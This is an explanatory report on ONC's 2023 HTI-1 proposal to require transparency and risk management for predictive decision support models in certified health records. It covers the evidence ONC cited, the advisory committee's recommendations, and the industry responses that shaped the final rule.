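# The April 2023 HTI-1 proposal on decision support interventions and the public response to it

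## What was ONC trying to change, and why in 2023?

In April 2023, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed a rule called "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability: Certification Program Updates, Algorithm Transparency, and Information Sharing", or HTI-1. ONC is the part of the federal health department that runs the certification of electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which clinicians keep and read patient records. Much of the rule concerns data standards and the exchange of records, but one part deals with artificial intelligence. In it, ONC wanted to replace its old requirement for clinical decision support (CDS) with a broader one for "decision support interventions" (DSIs), a term that covers alerts, order sets, risk scores and dashboards, and now explicitly included predictive models. Vendors of certified EHRs would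 have had to show users what went into such models and how the models performed in tests, and to publish a summary of how the vendors manage the risks.

A proposed rule is not legally binding. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how federal agencies make rules, an agency publishes a draft with its reasons and takes written comments from anyone. It then answers the main comments in a final rule, which has legal force and may differ from the draft. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023) was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on April 18, 2023, and the public had nine weeks, until June 20, to comment. ONC had to protect that process while it was under way, so Marchesini, Everson and Smith (2023), in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a slide deck for ONC's outside advisers, cautioned that only the published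 text counted as the official proposal.

### A voluntary program with money behind it

Certification is legally voluntary. The HITECH Act of 2009 required ONC to keep or recognize a program under which developers can have their software tested against a list of criteria. Each criterion describes something the software must be able to do or its developer must keep doing. A certified piece of software is called a Health IT Module and is usually an EHR or part of one.

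Vendors take part because their customers need certified records. The same act authorized Medicare and Medicaid to pay hospitals and clinicians for adopting these records and putting them to "meaningful use". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, puts the cost at $30 billion. Medicare still relies on ONC's certificates in its Promoting Interoperability Program and in part of its Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts what Medicare pays clinicians. Customers who buy an uncertified record could therefore lose Medicare money.

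The most important list of requirements here is the "Base EHR" definition, which sets the minimum capabilities a record needs before a hospital or clinician can use it to satisfy those Medicare programs. Decision support is on the list because Congress included the capacity to provide it in the statutory definition of a qualified record. ONC proposed that until the end of 2024 a vendor could meet the Base EHR definition with either the old decision support criterion or the new one. On January 1, 2025, the old criterion would expire and only the new one would count. Almost any vendor that sells to American hospitals would therefore have had about twenty months from the proposal to comply.

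The proposal would not have required anyone to offer predictive models. ONC's *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care* (2023) explained that the extra duties would apply only where a certified module "enables or interfaces with" one. The certificate holder would have these duties even if a hospital or an AI company built the model, and much of the later argument was about this.

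### Decision support before HTI-1

Decision support has been one of ONC's certification criteria since the agency adopted the first set in 2010. The original criterion required software that could run rules suited to a specialty or a clinical priority, produce alerts and care suggestions in real time, and count how many alerts users responded to. ONC did not specify what the support was for, apart from checks for drug interactions and allergies.

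In 2012, largely on the advice of its policy committee, ONC added requirements. The software had to display the source or citation behind a piece of advice and let users configure it for the patient's context, such as inpatient or outpatient care, medications and laboratory results. The advice had to appear at a relevant point in the clinician's work, reach someone able to act on it, and be part of the record instead of a separate program.

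The decision support criterion in force in 2023 dates from ONC's 2015 rule (section 170.315(a)(9) of the federal regulations). It gave users the right to review four "source attributes" of each intervention: the bibliographic citation, the developer, the source of funding, and the dates of release and revision. The funding source matters because drug makers, pharmacies and laboratories sometimes develop decision support, and they profit from the treatment that a clinician then selects. ONC warned that paying a vendor to integrate such a tool may violate the federal anti-kickback statute.

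Public comments also changed the 2015 rule. ONC had proposed that certified software record how each user responded to an intervention, for example by accepting, ignoring or overriding it. Commenters replied that existing systems already let clinicians document such decisions, and ONC left the requirement out. It proposed a version of the requirement again in HTI-1, arguing that the function was still far from common and that newer research had confirmed its value.

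The four attributes suit what ONC calls evidence-based decision support, which uses pre-defined rules based on expert consensus, such as a clinical guideline. A doctor who doubts such an alert can look up the guideline. The attributes are of little use for a predictive model, which learns relationships from training data. A doctor using one would want to know whose records the developers trained it on, what outcome it predicts, and how well it performed on patients elsewhere. A citation and a date may not include any of this information.

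### The case for change

ONC's premise was that certified electronic health records had become the main way models reach clinicians. Developers train models on data from the records, and the models then draw live inputs from the records and display their results there. Some models come from the record vendor, and others come from hospitals or outside companies that deploy them through the vendor's software. Not all of them are clinical. ONC mentioned models that prompt a clinic to double-book certain patients, and others that feed into prior authorization, the process in which an insurer approves a treatment in advance.

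The Trump and Biden administrations had also both taken an interest in AI. The Trump administration issued an executive order on trustworthy AI in the federal government in December 2020. The Biden administration published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 and, in a February 2023 executive order, told agencies to root out bias in the design and use of AI. ONC cited all three documents, and it had set out its own thinking in a series of blog posts over the previous year. Even so, this was an unfamiliar subject for an agency that mostly writes data standards. Steven Lane, opening the discussion in ONC's *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023 Meeting Transcript* (2023), called it "really a new domain" for ONC rulemaking.

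Much of the argument that something was wrong rested on three studies. The best known, by Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science* in 2019, examined a widely used algorithm for finding patients with high health needs. As ONC recounted it, the algorithm gave Black patients systematically lower scores than White patients who had similar numbers of chronic conditions. This happened because the model predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care, and costs are lower for Black patients because of structural bias and differences in access. A health system that used the scores to fill places in a preventive program may have picked far more White patients than Black patients of similar health. Of the three cases, this one fits ONC's remedy best, since disclosing that the model predicted cost would have alerted a careful buyer, though the buyer would still have had to see why that mattered.

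The second study tested a model built by Epic Systems, a large EHR vendor, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model in place. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against past records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The records ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported a substantially higher figure. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that in the study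 the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic disputed the research. In a statement carried by Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. One of the researchers granted, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and the researchers thought Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes alone, was too imprecise to matter to patients. This arguably helps ONC's case more than an error would have, because both performance figures could be correct, and a hospital that did not know the definitions behind them could not choose between them.

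Later studies have been more favorable to the product. In outside tests, the first version's area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Epic released a second version in November 2022, five months before ONC's proposal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different kind of model, which trains on local data and uses a consensus clinical definition of sepsis. When *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health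 systems, the area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, though most alerts were still false and results differed considerably between institutions. ONC's example was therefore already going out of date when the proposal appeared, but later studies support the lesson ONC drew from it, that a model's performance in one place is a poor guide to its performance in another.

The third study examined what vendors tell their customers about predictive models. ONC cited the 2021 preprint of the paper, which was published as *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022). The study compiled 220 distinct items from 15 published guidelines on how to document a predictive model. Four reviewers then read the user documents for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models and marked which of the applicable items the documents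 for each model covered. Median coverage was 39%, and the reviewers were told to give credit when in doubt.

The gaps were mostly in information that matters for deciding whether to trust a model. Only four of the 12 documents described a test on outside data, and only four reported performance by subgroup. None gave confidence intervals. Funding disclosure was applicable to ten of the documents, but none of them identified a funder, which ONC had required since 2015 for guideline-based decision support.

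ONC used the study by Lu and colleagues to argue that commonly used models often fall short of voluntary guidelines. The study supports that claim, but it also found that nine of the 12 items most often requested in the guidelines appeared in every document. Lu and colleagues called the full list of 220 items burdensome for developers and overwhelming for users. They looked at only one vendor, which added confidence intervals and details on missing data after discussing the preprint with them, although no rule required it.

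### Lemons, and the choice of disclosure over approval

ONC used George Akerlof's account of the used car market to explain why voluntary reporting would not improve on its own. In that market, sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Buyers therefore refuse to pay extra for quality they cannot verify, owners of good cars withdraw, and the average car on sale gets worse. ONC's *Back to the Future*, an earlier post in the blog series, applied this to predictive models and described three symptoms to look for: some hospitals buy bad models or use decent ones in the wrong setting, others buy nothing and keep using simple tools that are decades old, and developers who spend money on quality fail to earn it back and leave the market.

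The evidence for these symptoms was uneven. The sepsis model is a reasonable example of hospitals adopting a product and discovering its weakness late. ONC had little evidence that good developers were leaving the market, beyond its observation that many firms were entering and leaving, which is true of most young industries. It wrote only that it was "watching for signs" of each symptom. The analogy is also loose in one respect, because Epic's sepsis model comes with Epic's record system, so a hospital does not shop for it the way a driver shops for a car. Better information would help such a hospital decide whether to switch the model on, but it might do less to reward a competitor.

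ONC saw two standard remedies for a market of this kind. A trusted body can certify quality, as medical boards do for doctors and the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, including some 300 that use AI. Or the law can require sellers to disclose information, as with nutrition labels and the mileage and accident data behind used car history reports. ONC chose disclosure for HTI-1. It also added risk management duties modeled on banking, where regulators issued guidance on validating models in 2000 and, after the 2008 financial crisis, widened it to cover how a bank governs its models.

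The purpose of the disclosures was to let users judge whether a model is "FAVES", ONC's acronym for fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC defined the five words as follows:

- Fair: the model shows no bias or favoritism toward a person or group because of their inherent or acquired characteristics.
- Appropriate: it is well matched to the setting and the population in which people use it.
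- Valid: it estimates what it should, accurately, both in the developer's data and in data from elsewhere.
- Effective: it has shown a meaningful benefit in real-world conditions.
- Safe: it carries no unacceptable risks, including risks to privacy and security, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

ONC set no minimum score for any of these qualities. Industry groups were working on several ways to measure and communicate them, including "model cards" and "nutrition labels" for models, but had not reached consensus, and ONC thought it premature to write specific measures or thresholds into a regulation. It also said it did not intend to approve models or guarantee their quality. Users would judge for themselves whether a model was acceptable. Mediocre performance alone would not keep a model out of a certified record, as long as users could see how well it performed.

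## What did the advisory committee and patient groups ask ONC to add?

ONC asked its standing group of outside advisers, the Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC), to review the whole HTI-1 proposal and recommend changes, and a task force did most of the work. ONC's *Recommendations on the Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023) lists 17 members. Hans Buitendijk came from the health record vendor Oracle Health. Others came from hospital systems such as HCA Healthcare and UCLA Health, state and federal public health agencies, an insurer and a genetic testing company. Anna McCollister, who has diabetes, was the only member who sat as an individual, and she argued the patient's side throughout. She has also worked on two health technology startups, so she worried about what new rules would cost small developers.

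The task force met 22 times in seven weeks and delivered 67 recommendations on June 15, 2023, five days before public comments closed. Eight of them, numbers 12 to 19, concern decision support. The full committee considered the full set the same day, made two changes, and adopted everything by voice vote with no opposition or abstentions, according to the transcript in ONC's *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee (HITAC) Meeting* (2023). The vote is limited evidence of agreement, because members spent about 80 minutes on the entire package, from laboratory codes to patient consent, and voted on it as a block. The disagreements came earlier, in task force meetings on April 26, May 31 and June 7. ONC's transcripts of all three are titled *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023 Meeting* (2023).

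### The patient's case

On May 3 the task force heard from Grace Cordovano of Enlightening Results, whom it had invited to speak for patients and their caregivers. In the transcript published by ONC (2023), Cordovano praised the proposal but objected that it still treated the clinician as the only user of decision support. She wanted patients to count as users too, and expected that some would one day choose where to get care based on the tools a provider had.

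Cordovano's biggest concern was that patients had no way to see, or even request, a predictive model's outputs about them. She asked ONC to say whether these outputs count as "electronic health information", the data covered by federal rules on information sharing. She also asked whether they belong to the "designated record set", the records that patients have a right to obtain under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. If they do, a patient could request a risk score just as they would a laboratory result. She also asked who would define "fair" and fair to whom, what would happen to errors already in medical records that models would use as data, and where a patient could report bias.

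ONC's staff could answer only some of this. Kathryn Marchesini pointed to the proposal's preamble, which said that the designated record set could include the data behind a recommendation and information about the use of a predictive model. Steven Lane, co-chair of the task force, then asked whether patients who use a portal are "users" of certified software. The staff replied that ONC had intentionally left the term undefined. When Lane asked which parts of a decision support tool count as electronic health information, Marchesini encouraged him to look into existing HIPAA guidance.

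The definition of a user mattered because the proposal would have required software to show "users" source attributes, such as a model's intended use and test results. On May 31 McCollister asked for a recommendation that patients count as users. The other chair, Steven Eichner of the Texas health department, said he believed they already did and promised to check. Four weeks earlier, ONC's staff had declined to confirm that patients counted. Recommendations 12 to 19 do not settle whether patients are users, and they do not mention Cordovano's question about outputs. Eichner suggested passing her broader request, that ONC spell out the role of patients, to the group that writes the committee's annual report.

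### Open web pages and a label for patients

ONC had asked the public whether developers should publish source attributes, whether patients should be able to see them electronically, and whether existing rules did enough to ensure open discussion of predictive models, including between clinicians and patients. Cordovano supported both publication and electronic access.

The task force agreed about publication. In Recommendation 15 it asked that the developer of a decision support tool post the attributes on a public web page that requires no login and that search engines can index. It also wanted ONC to work toward a standard, machine-readable format, starting with a common document that developers could give to record vendors. On May 31 Eichner said a patient could then read about a tool before an appointment, and a hospital could discover tools it did not yet use. Nobody would have to maintain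 a registry, since search engines would find the pages. Buitendijk was hesitant because clinicians draw on many kinds of knowledge, and he said a public list of software tools might give a partial picture of how they decide.

Deciding who would have to publish was harder. Members agreed that it should be whoever built the tool, not the record vendor that connected it. This makes sense because the builder has the information, but ONC's program binds only companies that certify software, so an AI company or a hospital with no certified product could have ignored the rule. ONC could have required certified vendors to publish whatever attributes they held, but chose not to. Its final rule, published in January 2024, requires the software to show attributes to "a limited set of identified users". Vendors must publish only a summary of how they manage risks.

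In Recommendation 12, which was more modest and more successful, the task force asked ONC to require disclosure of the patient characteristics that developers use to build and train a tool. ONC already planned something similar, and the final rule requires vendors to describe how well the training data represent different demographic groups.

Several members doubted that disclosure would be enough. McCollister called transparency a baseline and said it was unfair to expect patients with jobs, families and an illness to study the details of each tool. Medell Briggs-Malonson of UCLA Health worried that clinicians, too, might read the attributes and still be unable to tell whether a tool suited a particular patient. She asked whether ONC would describe what a strong tool looks like. Jordan Everson of ONC said the proposal did not give the agency that role.

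In Recommendation 16, the task force asked ONC to work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to develop a label like the one on packaged food. It would cover at least a tool's data sources, outputs, expected benefits and any limits in its testing. Once the format existed, every patient-facing interface that draws on such tools would have to use it. Buitendijk thought the label should come after the final rule, because a model is harder to summarize than a food and the label would have to make sense to patients. McCollister agreed that it would take time and testing, but wanted ONC to start at once.

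The label was also the subject of the committee's only real amendment from the floor. On June 15, Sheryl Turney of the insurer Elevance Health asked to make the label part of certification. Lane offered to add that ONC should "eventually require" it, but Eichner preferred "actionable steps" because "eventually" could mean a very long time. The final rule prescribes a list of attributes but no label or common layout.

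In the related Recommendation 14, the task force asked ONC and the FDA to require that clinicians and patients help choose a tool's inputs and outputs, and that developers publish how those groups were involved. The publication requirement came from McCollister, who did not want a developer to count asking their own mother as patient input.

The task force made no recommendation on ONC's third question, about discussing models with patients, although members cared about it. Eichner said he would want to know several days before an appointment which tool his doctors planned to use, so that he could raise concerns. Aaron Miri of Baptist Health, a hospital system that was experimenting with a private version of ChatGPT, asked how the system should notify patients if the results were ever used in their care. Hospitals and clinicians would have to give such notice, but certification rules do not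 bind them. ONC had asked for comment on its "communications" condition, which limits how far vendors can restrict what customers say about their products. Strengthening that condition could remove an obstacle to discussing models openly with patients, but it would not require doctors to do so. The final rule does not require anyone to tell patients that a model was used.

### Warnings for patients whom a tool does not fit

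McCollister's history explains much of what the task force asked for next. She told the May 3 session that emergency room doctors, following clinical guidelines, had wanted to give her more insulin than she needs. She is very sensitive to insulin, and an overdose can kill. So far she had always been conscious and able to refuse. She feared that developers would build the same guidelines into a model, where neither she nor her doctor could see them.

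Recommendation 13 would make warnings a condition of certification. A tool would have to warn its user in any of these cases:

- An essential input is missing.
- A value falls outside the range or coding system that the tool expects.
- Something in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or test result, means that the tool should not be used.

Testers could check this with synthetic patient records that include rare diseases. Eichner at first questioned the need for a warning, since he could not imagine a program that would fail to report a missing variable. McCollister had never written such a program and did not know whether they already report missing variables, but said it would be "awesome" if they did. Eichner's point is fair for simple calculators, but many predictive models fill in missing variables with typical values and return a score anyway, so the warning would have been useful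 for those models.

Warnings about the patients a tool will fail are the most valuable and the hardest to write, because somebody has to identify those patients in advance. McCollister argued that even the best and most well-intentioned developer would miss some. Recommendation 17 would therefore let clinicians and patients tell developers about groups for whom a tool might be risky, such as people with a rare condition who were scarce in the training data. Once the developer had assessed a report, the risk would go into the warnings and onto the label. On the day of the vote, Briggs-Malonson added item 19A, which would make frequent monitoring after deployment part of certification, to catch unintended effects on demographic groups and on people with rare conditions.

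ONC could not easily impose much of this alone. It could test whether certified software displays a warning, but the task force wanted the tool itself to produce one, and Jeff Smith of ONC had explained on April 26 that the agency certifies the software, not the decision support intervention. Four of the eight recommendations therefore call for work with the FDA. Jim Jirjis of HCA Healthcare argued that the FDA already regulated outside companies' clinical algorithms as medical devices, so HTI-1 only had to ensure that their information reached the clinician. This overstated the FDA's authority, because Congress removed some decision support for clinicians from the legal definition of a device in 2016, and that definition never covered models that clinics use to decide which patients to double-book.

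Turney described a relative with vitamin D-resistant rickets who has to fight every quarter to get a vitamin D test paid for, because the insurer's decision tools treat the test as unnecessary for the average person. Eichner replied that the proposed warnings would address such cases. But the warnings would help only if the person who saw them could overrule the tool, and an insurer's software may never interact with a certified record.

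ONC did not adopt the warnings. It finalized a way for users to record feedback in certified software, but only on evidence-based interventions, not on the predictive models that had prompted Recommendation 17.

### A limit on language models

The task force took up large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Everson had already said on April 26 that the proposal covered these models because developers train them to predict the next word in a set of data. They would therefore be subject to the same disclosure requirements as a sepsis score.

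In Recommendation 18, the task force asked ONC to limit the use of language models in or through certified software until people understood the models better and knew more about how to reduce their risks. The limit would not apply if the developer could "clearly articulate the data sources and logic used to produce outputs". This was the most restrictive of the eight recommendations, and it got very little debate. On June 7, minutes before the session ended, Fillipe Southerland of the software company Yardi Systems worried that "limit" was too strong a word for a technology that was changing so fast. McCollister pointed to the exception for developers who could explain their models. Eichner said he had shared Southerland's reaction but that the exception was enough.

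Members may have understood the text differently. Southerland, Eichner and McCollister treated it as a disclosure condition that a good developer could meet. Eliel Oliveira of Dell Medical School, who praised it on June 15, took it to mean that little should go ahead until there was certification for tools that nobody had tested in health care. The wording allows both readings. A developer can describe in general terms how a language model learns and generates text, and a lenient regulator might accept that. But nobody could trace a particular sentence back to its reasons the way a doctor can trace an alert to a guideline, so a strict regulator could have kept out almost every language model on the market.

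Recommendation 18 was at least partly within ONC's power, unlike the label or the monitoring of outside tools, because the agency can set conditions on what certified vendors build in. The policy objection is that ONC had chosen to let users judge models for themselves, and the recommendation would have required ONC to decide whether a developer's explanation was good enough. The final rule sets no separate limit on language models.

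### "Enables" or "interfaces with"

In Recommendation 19, the task force asked ONC to clarify which models the proposal covered. Smith had explained that a certified module "enables" a model when the calculation runs inside the module, and "interfaces with" one when it launches an outside model or delivers that model's output. Buitendijk compared the two to a two-way and a one-way street, but Everson was not sure the comparison worked for an outside app embedded in the record. Everson confirmed that the transparency duties were the same in both cases. Buitendijk then wondered why ONC drew the distinction at all, and the task force asked the agency to explain it.

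Briggs-Malonson had found a more serious gap. If an outside developer withheld a tool's attributes, the vendor would only have to mark them as unavailable, and a hospital could keep using the tool. ONC's staff hoped the blanks would discourage users. Jirjis thought buyers could insist on the information, and said HCA might refuse to deal with an AI company that would not supply it. But HCA is one of the country's largest hospital chains, and a small clinic would have much less leverage. ONC dropped the phrase "enables or interfaces with" from the final rule.

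## What did EHR vendors, health systems and AI developers say about scope and burden?

In the preamble to its final rule, ONC (2024) described commenters on the decision support proposal as largely supportive but divided over the specifics. Supporters expected the proposal to increase accountability and reduce bias. Several commenters thought it was too weak, and one objected that it would not make developers test their models for fairness across patient populations. A minority opposed it as premature or beyond ONC's powers. The preamble does not name the commenters, though their interests are often easy to guess.

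EHR vendors spoke mainly through the EHR Association, a trade group with 30 members. Its executive committee included Hans Buitendijk of Oracle Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *EHR Association Leaders on HTI-1 Response*. The association's chair, David Bucciferro (2023), wrote in *The Undue Burden of ONC's HTI-1 On Providers, HIT Developers* that the association had long supported the rule's goals, but he objected to the deadlines and the amount of work for vendors and their customers. AHIMA, which represents health information professionals, later listed the new transparency requirements among the parts of the final rule it supported.

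### Which models should count

The proposed definition of a predictive DSI covered technology intended to support decisions with models or algorithms that "derive relationships from training or example data". The definition applied regardless of how risky the model was, whether its purpose was clinical, or who had built it. It would include both a neural network that finds tumors and a short equation that researchers fitted to patient data in the 1990s.

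Michael Blackman of the record vendor Greenway Health, speaking for the EHR Association, called the definition "overly broad", Fox reported in *EHRA takes issue with HTI-1's burdens, competing requirements*. He wanted it to be clear which tools were predictive and would need the extra disclosures. Many other commenters wanted ONC to cover only clinical or medical decisions, and several wanted it to concentrate on high-risk tools. One argued that regulating low-risk tools, such as those that help with billing and administrative notes, would not serve the public.

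ONC rejected all of these limits. It replied that risk is hard to assign when a tool affects care indirectly, and that administrative models can hurt patients too. Its main example was appointment scheduling, for which it cited Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) on machine learning and racial bias. The example is a good reason not to exempt administrative tools as a class, but a weaker reason to reject risk tiers, since a regulator that knew about the problem could put scheduling models in a high tier. A more persuasive objection to tiers is that somebody would have to assign every model to one, and vendors who already found the definition confusing would have had a second boundary to dispute.

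ONC described the final definition as "not markedly different" from the proposed one. It cut the words "or example" and "but not limited to", and the definition now covers technology that "supports" decisions, whatever its developer intended. The eleven examples ONC added, some of which are listed below, were probably more useful to vendors than the changes in wording.

| Tool | Likely a predictive DSI? | Reason |
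|---|---|---|
| Equation that estimates kidney function (eGFR) | Yes | Researchers derived it from patient data |
| SOFA score for organ failure | No | Experts agreed on its rules |
| Language model that drafts clinical notes | Yes | It learned from text and affects what the clinician documents |
| Model that routes messages based on who answered similar ones | Yes | It learned from past replies |
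| Fixed rules that route messages by type | No | They involve no training data |
| Children's growth chart | No | It describes how one variable is distributed |
| Body mass index | No | It is a fixed formula |

This definition classifies tools by how people built them, which produces some odd results. The SOFA score helps doctors judge how sick an intensive care patient is, yet vendors have to disclose less about it than about a model that sorts a clinic's inbox. This is still a sensible place to draw the line for a disclosure rule, because questions about training data make little sense for a score that a committee wrote.

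ONC conceded more to commenters on evidence-based decision support. They had feared that the category would include order sets, reference ranges, reminders and a vast number of billing rules. The final rule limits the category to interventions that the software actively presents to users during clinical work and that relate to a patient's care. It excludes rules that run in the background to manage resources or business processes.

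Commenters disagreed about whether the rule should cover language models. Some wanted them covered because careless use could harm patients or worsen bias. Others warned that the definition could cover companies that make general-purpose AI, and argued that ONC should evaluate such models only in a specific use. They also feared that the requirements would discourage uses that save staff time and have little to do with clinical judgment. ONC kept language models in scope. It did not accept that they are "black-boxes" about which a developer can disclose nothing of value, and it called its list of attributes a minimum that vendors and users could add to. The companies that make the models got most of their relief from a separate change to who is responsible for a model.

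### Models that somebody else built

The proposal would have required vendors to attest "yes" or "no" to whether their certified software "enables or interfaces with" a predictive DSI. Those that answered "no" would have avoided the extra duties, because ONC wanted to spare vendors whose software didn't involve predictive models.

Vendors replied that almost none of them could safely answer "no". Certified records must offer a standard interface for outside apps, and a hospital can connect an app through it without telling the vendor what the app does. If a vendor attested "no" and even one customer connected an outside model months later, it was unclear whether the vendor would have to go back to its certification body, change its answer and take on the additional duties. Vendors also could not easily get information about training data from companies with which they had no contract. Blackman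 told reporters that records often do not create the decision support they display, and that "we often don't even know the answer" to questions about its source. The EHR Association wanted the outside companies to supply the information themselves, which would also save each vendor from documenting the same product separately.

Several commenters, including hospitals, asked ONC to exempt tools that health care providers build for their own use, arguing that providers understand these tools better than commercial products. This is true of the team that builds a model, but ONC pointed out that the clinicians who use it may know nothing about how their colleagues developed or tested it, so they could benefit from the same information as anyone else.

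Some commenters also questioned whether ONC had any authority over software that nobody had submitted for certification. ONC answered that Congress had included decision support in the definition of a qualified electronic record without specific limits, and had expected certification criteria to change with technology. That argument supports a broad criterion for certified records, but it is less clear that it would have supported duties triggered by whatever a customer chose to connect. ONC did not have to resolve that question because it dropped both the attestation and the phrase "enables or interfaces with".

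In the final rule, a vendor's main duties apply to predictive DSIs that it supplies as part of its certified software. These include models made by the vendor or its subsidiaries, and other companies' models that the vendor includes in what it offers customers, such as a licensed language model that comes with the EHR. The vendor must show users each model's source attributes and manage its risks. It has no such duties for a model that a hospital builds or buys elsewhere, even if the model runs on data from the EHR and displays its results there.

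This solved the vendors' problem but considerably narrowed what the rule covers. Doctors must be able to see how developers trained and tested a sepsis model if a record vendor licenses it and includes it in the product, but nobody has to provide that information if a hospital buys the same model directly and connects it to the same record. The difference might encourage vendors to leave outside models for their customers to connect, though few are likely to give up a popular feature to avoid some paperwork.

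ONC kept one part of the wider scheme by requiring every EHR certified to the new criterion to have fields where users can enter and edit the attributes of models from elsewhere. Under the proposal, a vendor that attested "no" could have left those fields out. Hospitals can therefore use the fields to document their own models. Small hospitals are less likely to build models, so they may depend more on those that come with the EHR, which the rule covers.

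The narrower scope also eased a confidentiality problem. Training data and test results can be commercially valuable, and an AI company may not want to give them to an EHR vendor that sells a competing model. ONC said vendors do not have to obtain this information for models they do not supply, and may design the fields so that the vendors cannot see what an outside company enters. ONC also dropped a proposed requirement that vendors document in detail how they manage risks.

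Vendors wanted model developers to provide the information, hospitals wanted their own tools exempted, and advocates of general-purpose AI wanted its developers exempted. ONC had direct power only over the vendors, so once it accepted that they could not be responsible for everyone else, it had no way to regulate hospitals or AI developers.

Although ONC narrowed the scope, it also required vendors, from January 1, 2025, to keep source attributes and risk management practices up to date for as long as their software is certified. The proposal had called for an annual review of risk management documents. ONC wanted the broader duty because models and the data behind them change, and an outdated statement of a model's intended use could lead a hospital to apply the model to the wrong patients.

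### Tools that the FDA already regulates

Some predictive tools are medical devices, and their makers already submit evidence about them to the FDA. Commenters asked ONC to exclude devices that the FDA had authorized. One commenter also wanted an exemption for outside companies' decision support tools that Congress had removed from the legal definition of a device. Together, these two exemptions would have covered most clinical products from outside companies.

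ONC refused both, saying that it and the FDA have separate powers and purposes. The FDA oversees whether a device is safe and effective, while ONC wanted clinicians to have information about the tools they use. ONC had consulted the FDA on the definition and expected device makers to reuse much of what they had already prepared. This is a fair answer to the complaint about duplicated work, at least for a company with a recent FDA file, but it does little to address the objection to having a second regulator.

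The change to "supplied by" probably removed more of the overlap than the coordination did. The record vendor has no disclosure duties for a device that a hospital buys directly. One commenter feared that vendors would demand source attributes for any laboratory test whose result came from an algorithm. ONC replied that such a test is out of scope if the laboratory runs the algorithm and the record only receives the result.

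HLTH (2025) reports that the EHR Association, a vendor group, argued in a letter of July 14, 2025, that dual oversight went beyond the 21st Century Cures Act, the 2016 law that removed some decision support from the FDA's authority. The association also criticized the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support software, saying it had "a chilling effect" on investment. ONC had presented its alignment with that guidance as a way to reduce the burden, but these vendors may have seen the alignment as adding to the problem.

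### Deadlines and work for hospitals

Bucciferro told reporters that developing, testing and safely deploying a new version of health record software often takes at least 18 to 24 months, according to Fox. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, another representative of the EHR Association, expected 14 or 15 months between the final rule and the deadline at the end of 2024. Large institutions want nine months to a year of that time for their own testing and training. The association asked for a deadline two years after the final rule.

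These estimates come from companies that would benefit from a later date, and they cover all of HTI-1, including its new data standards. But the basic complaint was reasonable, because a hospital cannot test software that its vendor has not finished. The association said that Medicare often leaves hospitals too little time to install and test new versions before they must use them. Burchell called ONC's impact analysis inaccurate, but was discussing a separate requirement to report data on how customers use certified software.

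HIMSS (2023), a health technology society with which the EHR Association is affiliated, suggested giving vendors until the end of 2026 to meet the decision support criterion and until the end of 2025 to meet every other revised criterion. ONC instead kept the decision support deadline at the end of 2024 and extended nearly every other timeline in the rule, in several cases to about the date HIMSS wanted. It also declined to put predictive models in a separate criterion with a later deadline.

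ONC gave several reasons for the deadline. Much of the required software resembled what vendors already had for the old criterion, the final scope was narrower, the technology was changing too fast to wait, and later dates for other requirements would let vendors concentrate on decision support. The first reason is convincing for the fields and menus, but less so for the information that goes in them, since a vendor with a dozen models might have to run new fairness tests or reconstruct how it had trained a model years earlier. Vendors had less time than Burchell had expected. ONC published the rule in the Federal Register on January 9, 2024, which left just under a year, and ONC's *HTI-1 Notice* then moved the effective date to March 11 without changing the deadline.

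Commenters also worried about clinicians' time. The proposal would have required software to let users give feedback on decision support and to record what action they took. Commenters warned that this could reduce well-designed tools to yes-or-no prompts. Blackman said that most decision support is passive and does not force a doctor to respond, and that more alerts would add to doctors' mental load. The EHR Association wanted the requirement to cover only alerts that interrupt the user. ONC limited the requirement to evidence-based support but included tools that do not interrupt. It added that hospitals could leave the function off and that no clinician would have to use it. ONC also dropped a requirement to support "infobuttons", which link a record to reference material, after most commenters on the subject favored removing it.

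### From burden to usefulness

The final rule did not end the confusion about scope. ONC's *DSI Criterion Resource Guide* (2024), issued in May, repeated that the requirements apply to predictive DSIs that certified developers supply. The next month, a developer asked what would happen if it did not certify something that was only "likely" in scope, given how much work certification involved. ONC's *Developer Roundtable QnA Factsheet* (2024) answered that this depended on other factors, such as whether the developer supplied the tool as part of its certified software. That is correct, but a company deciding whether to pay for compliance would have wanted a firmer answer.

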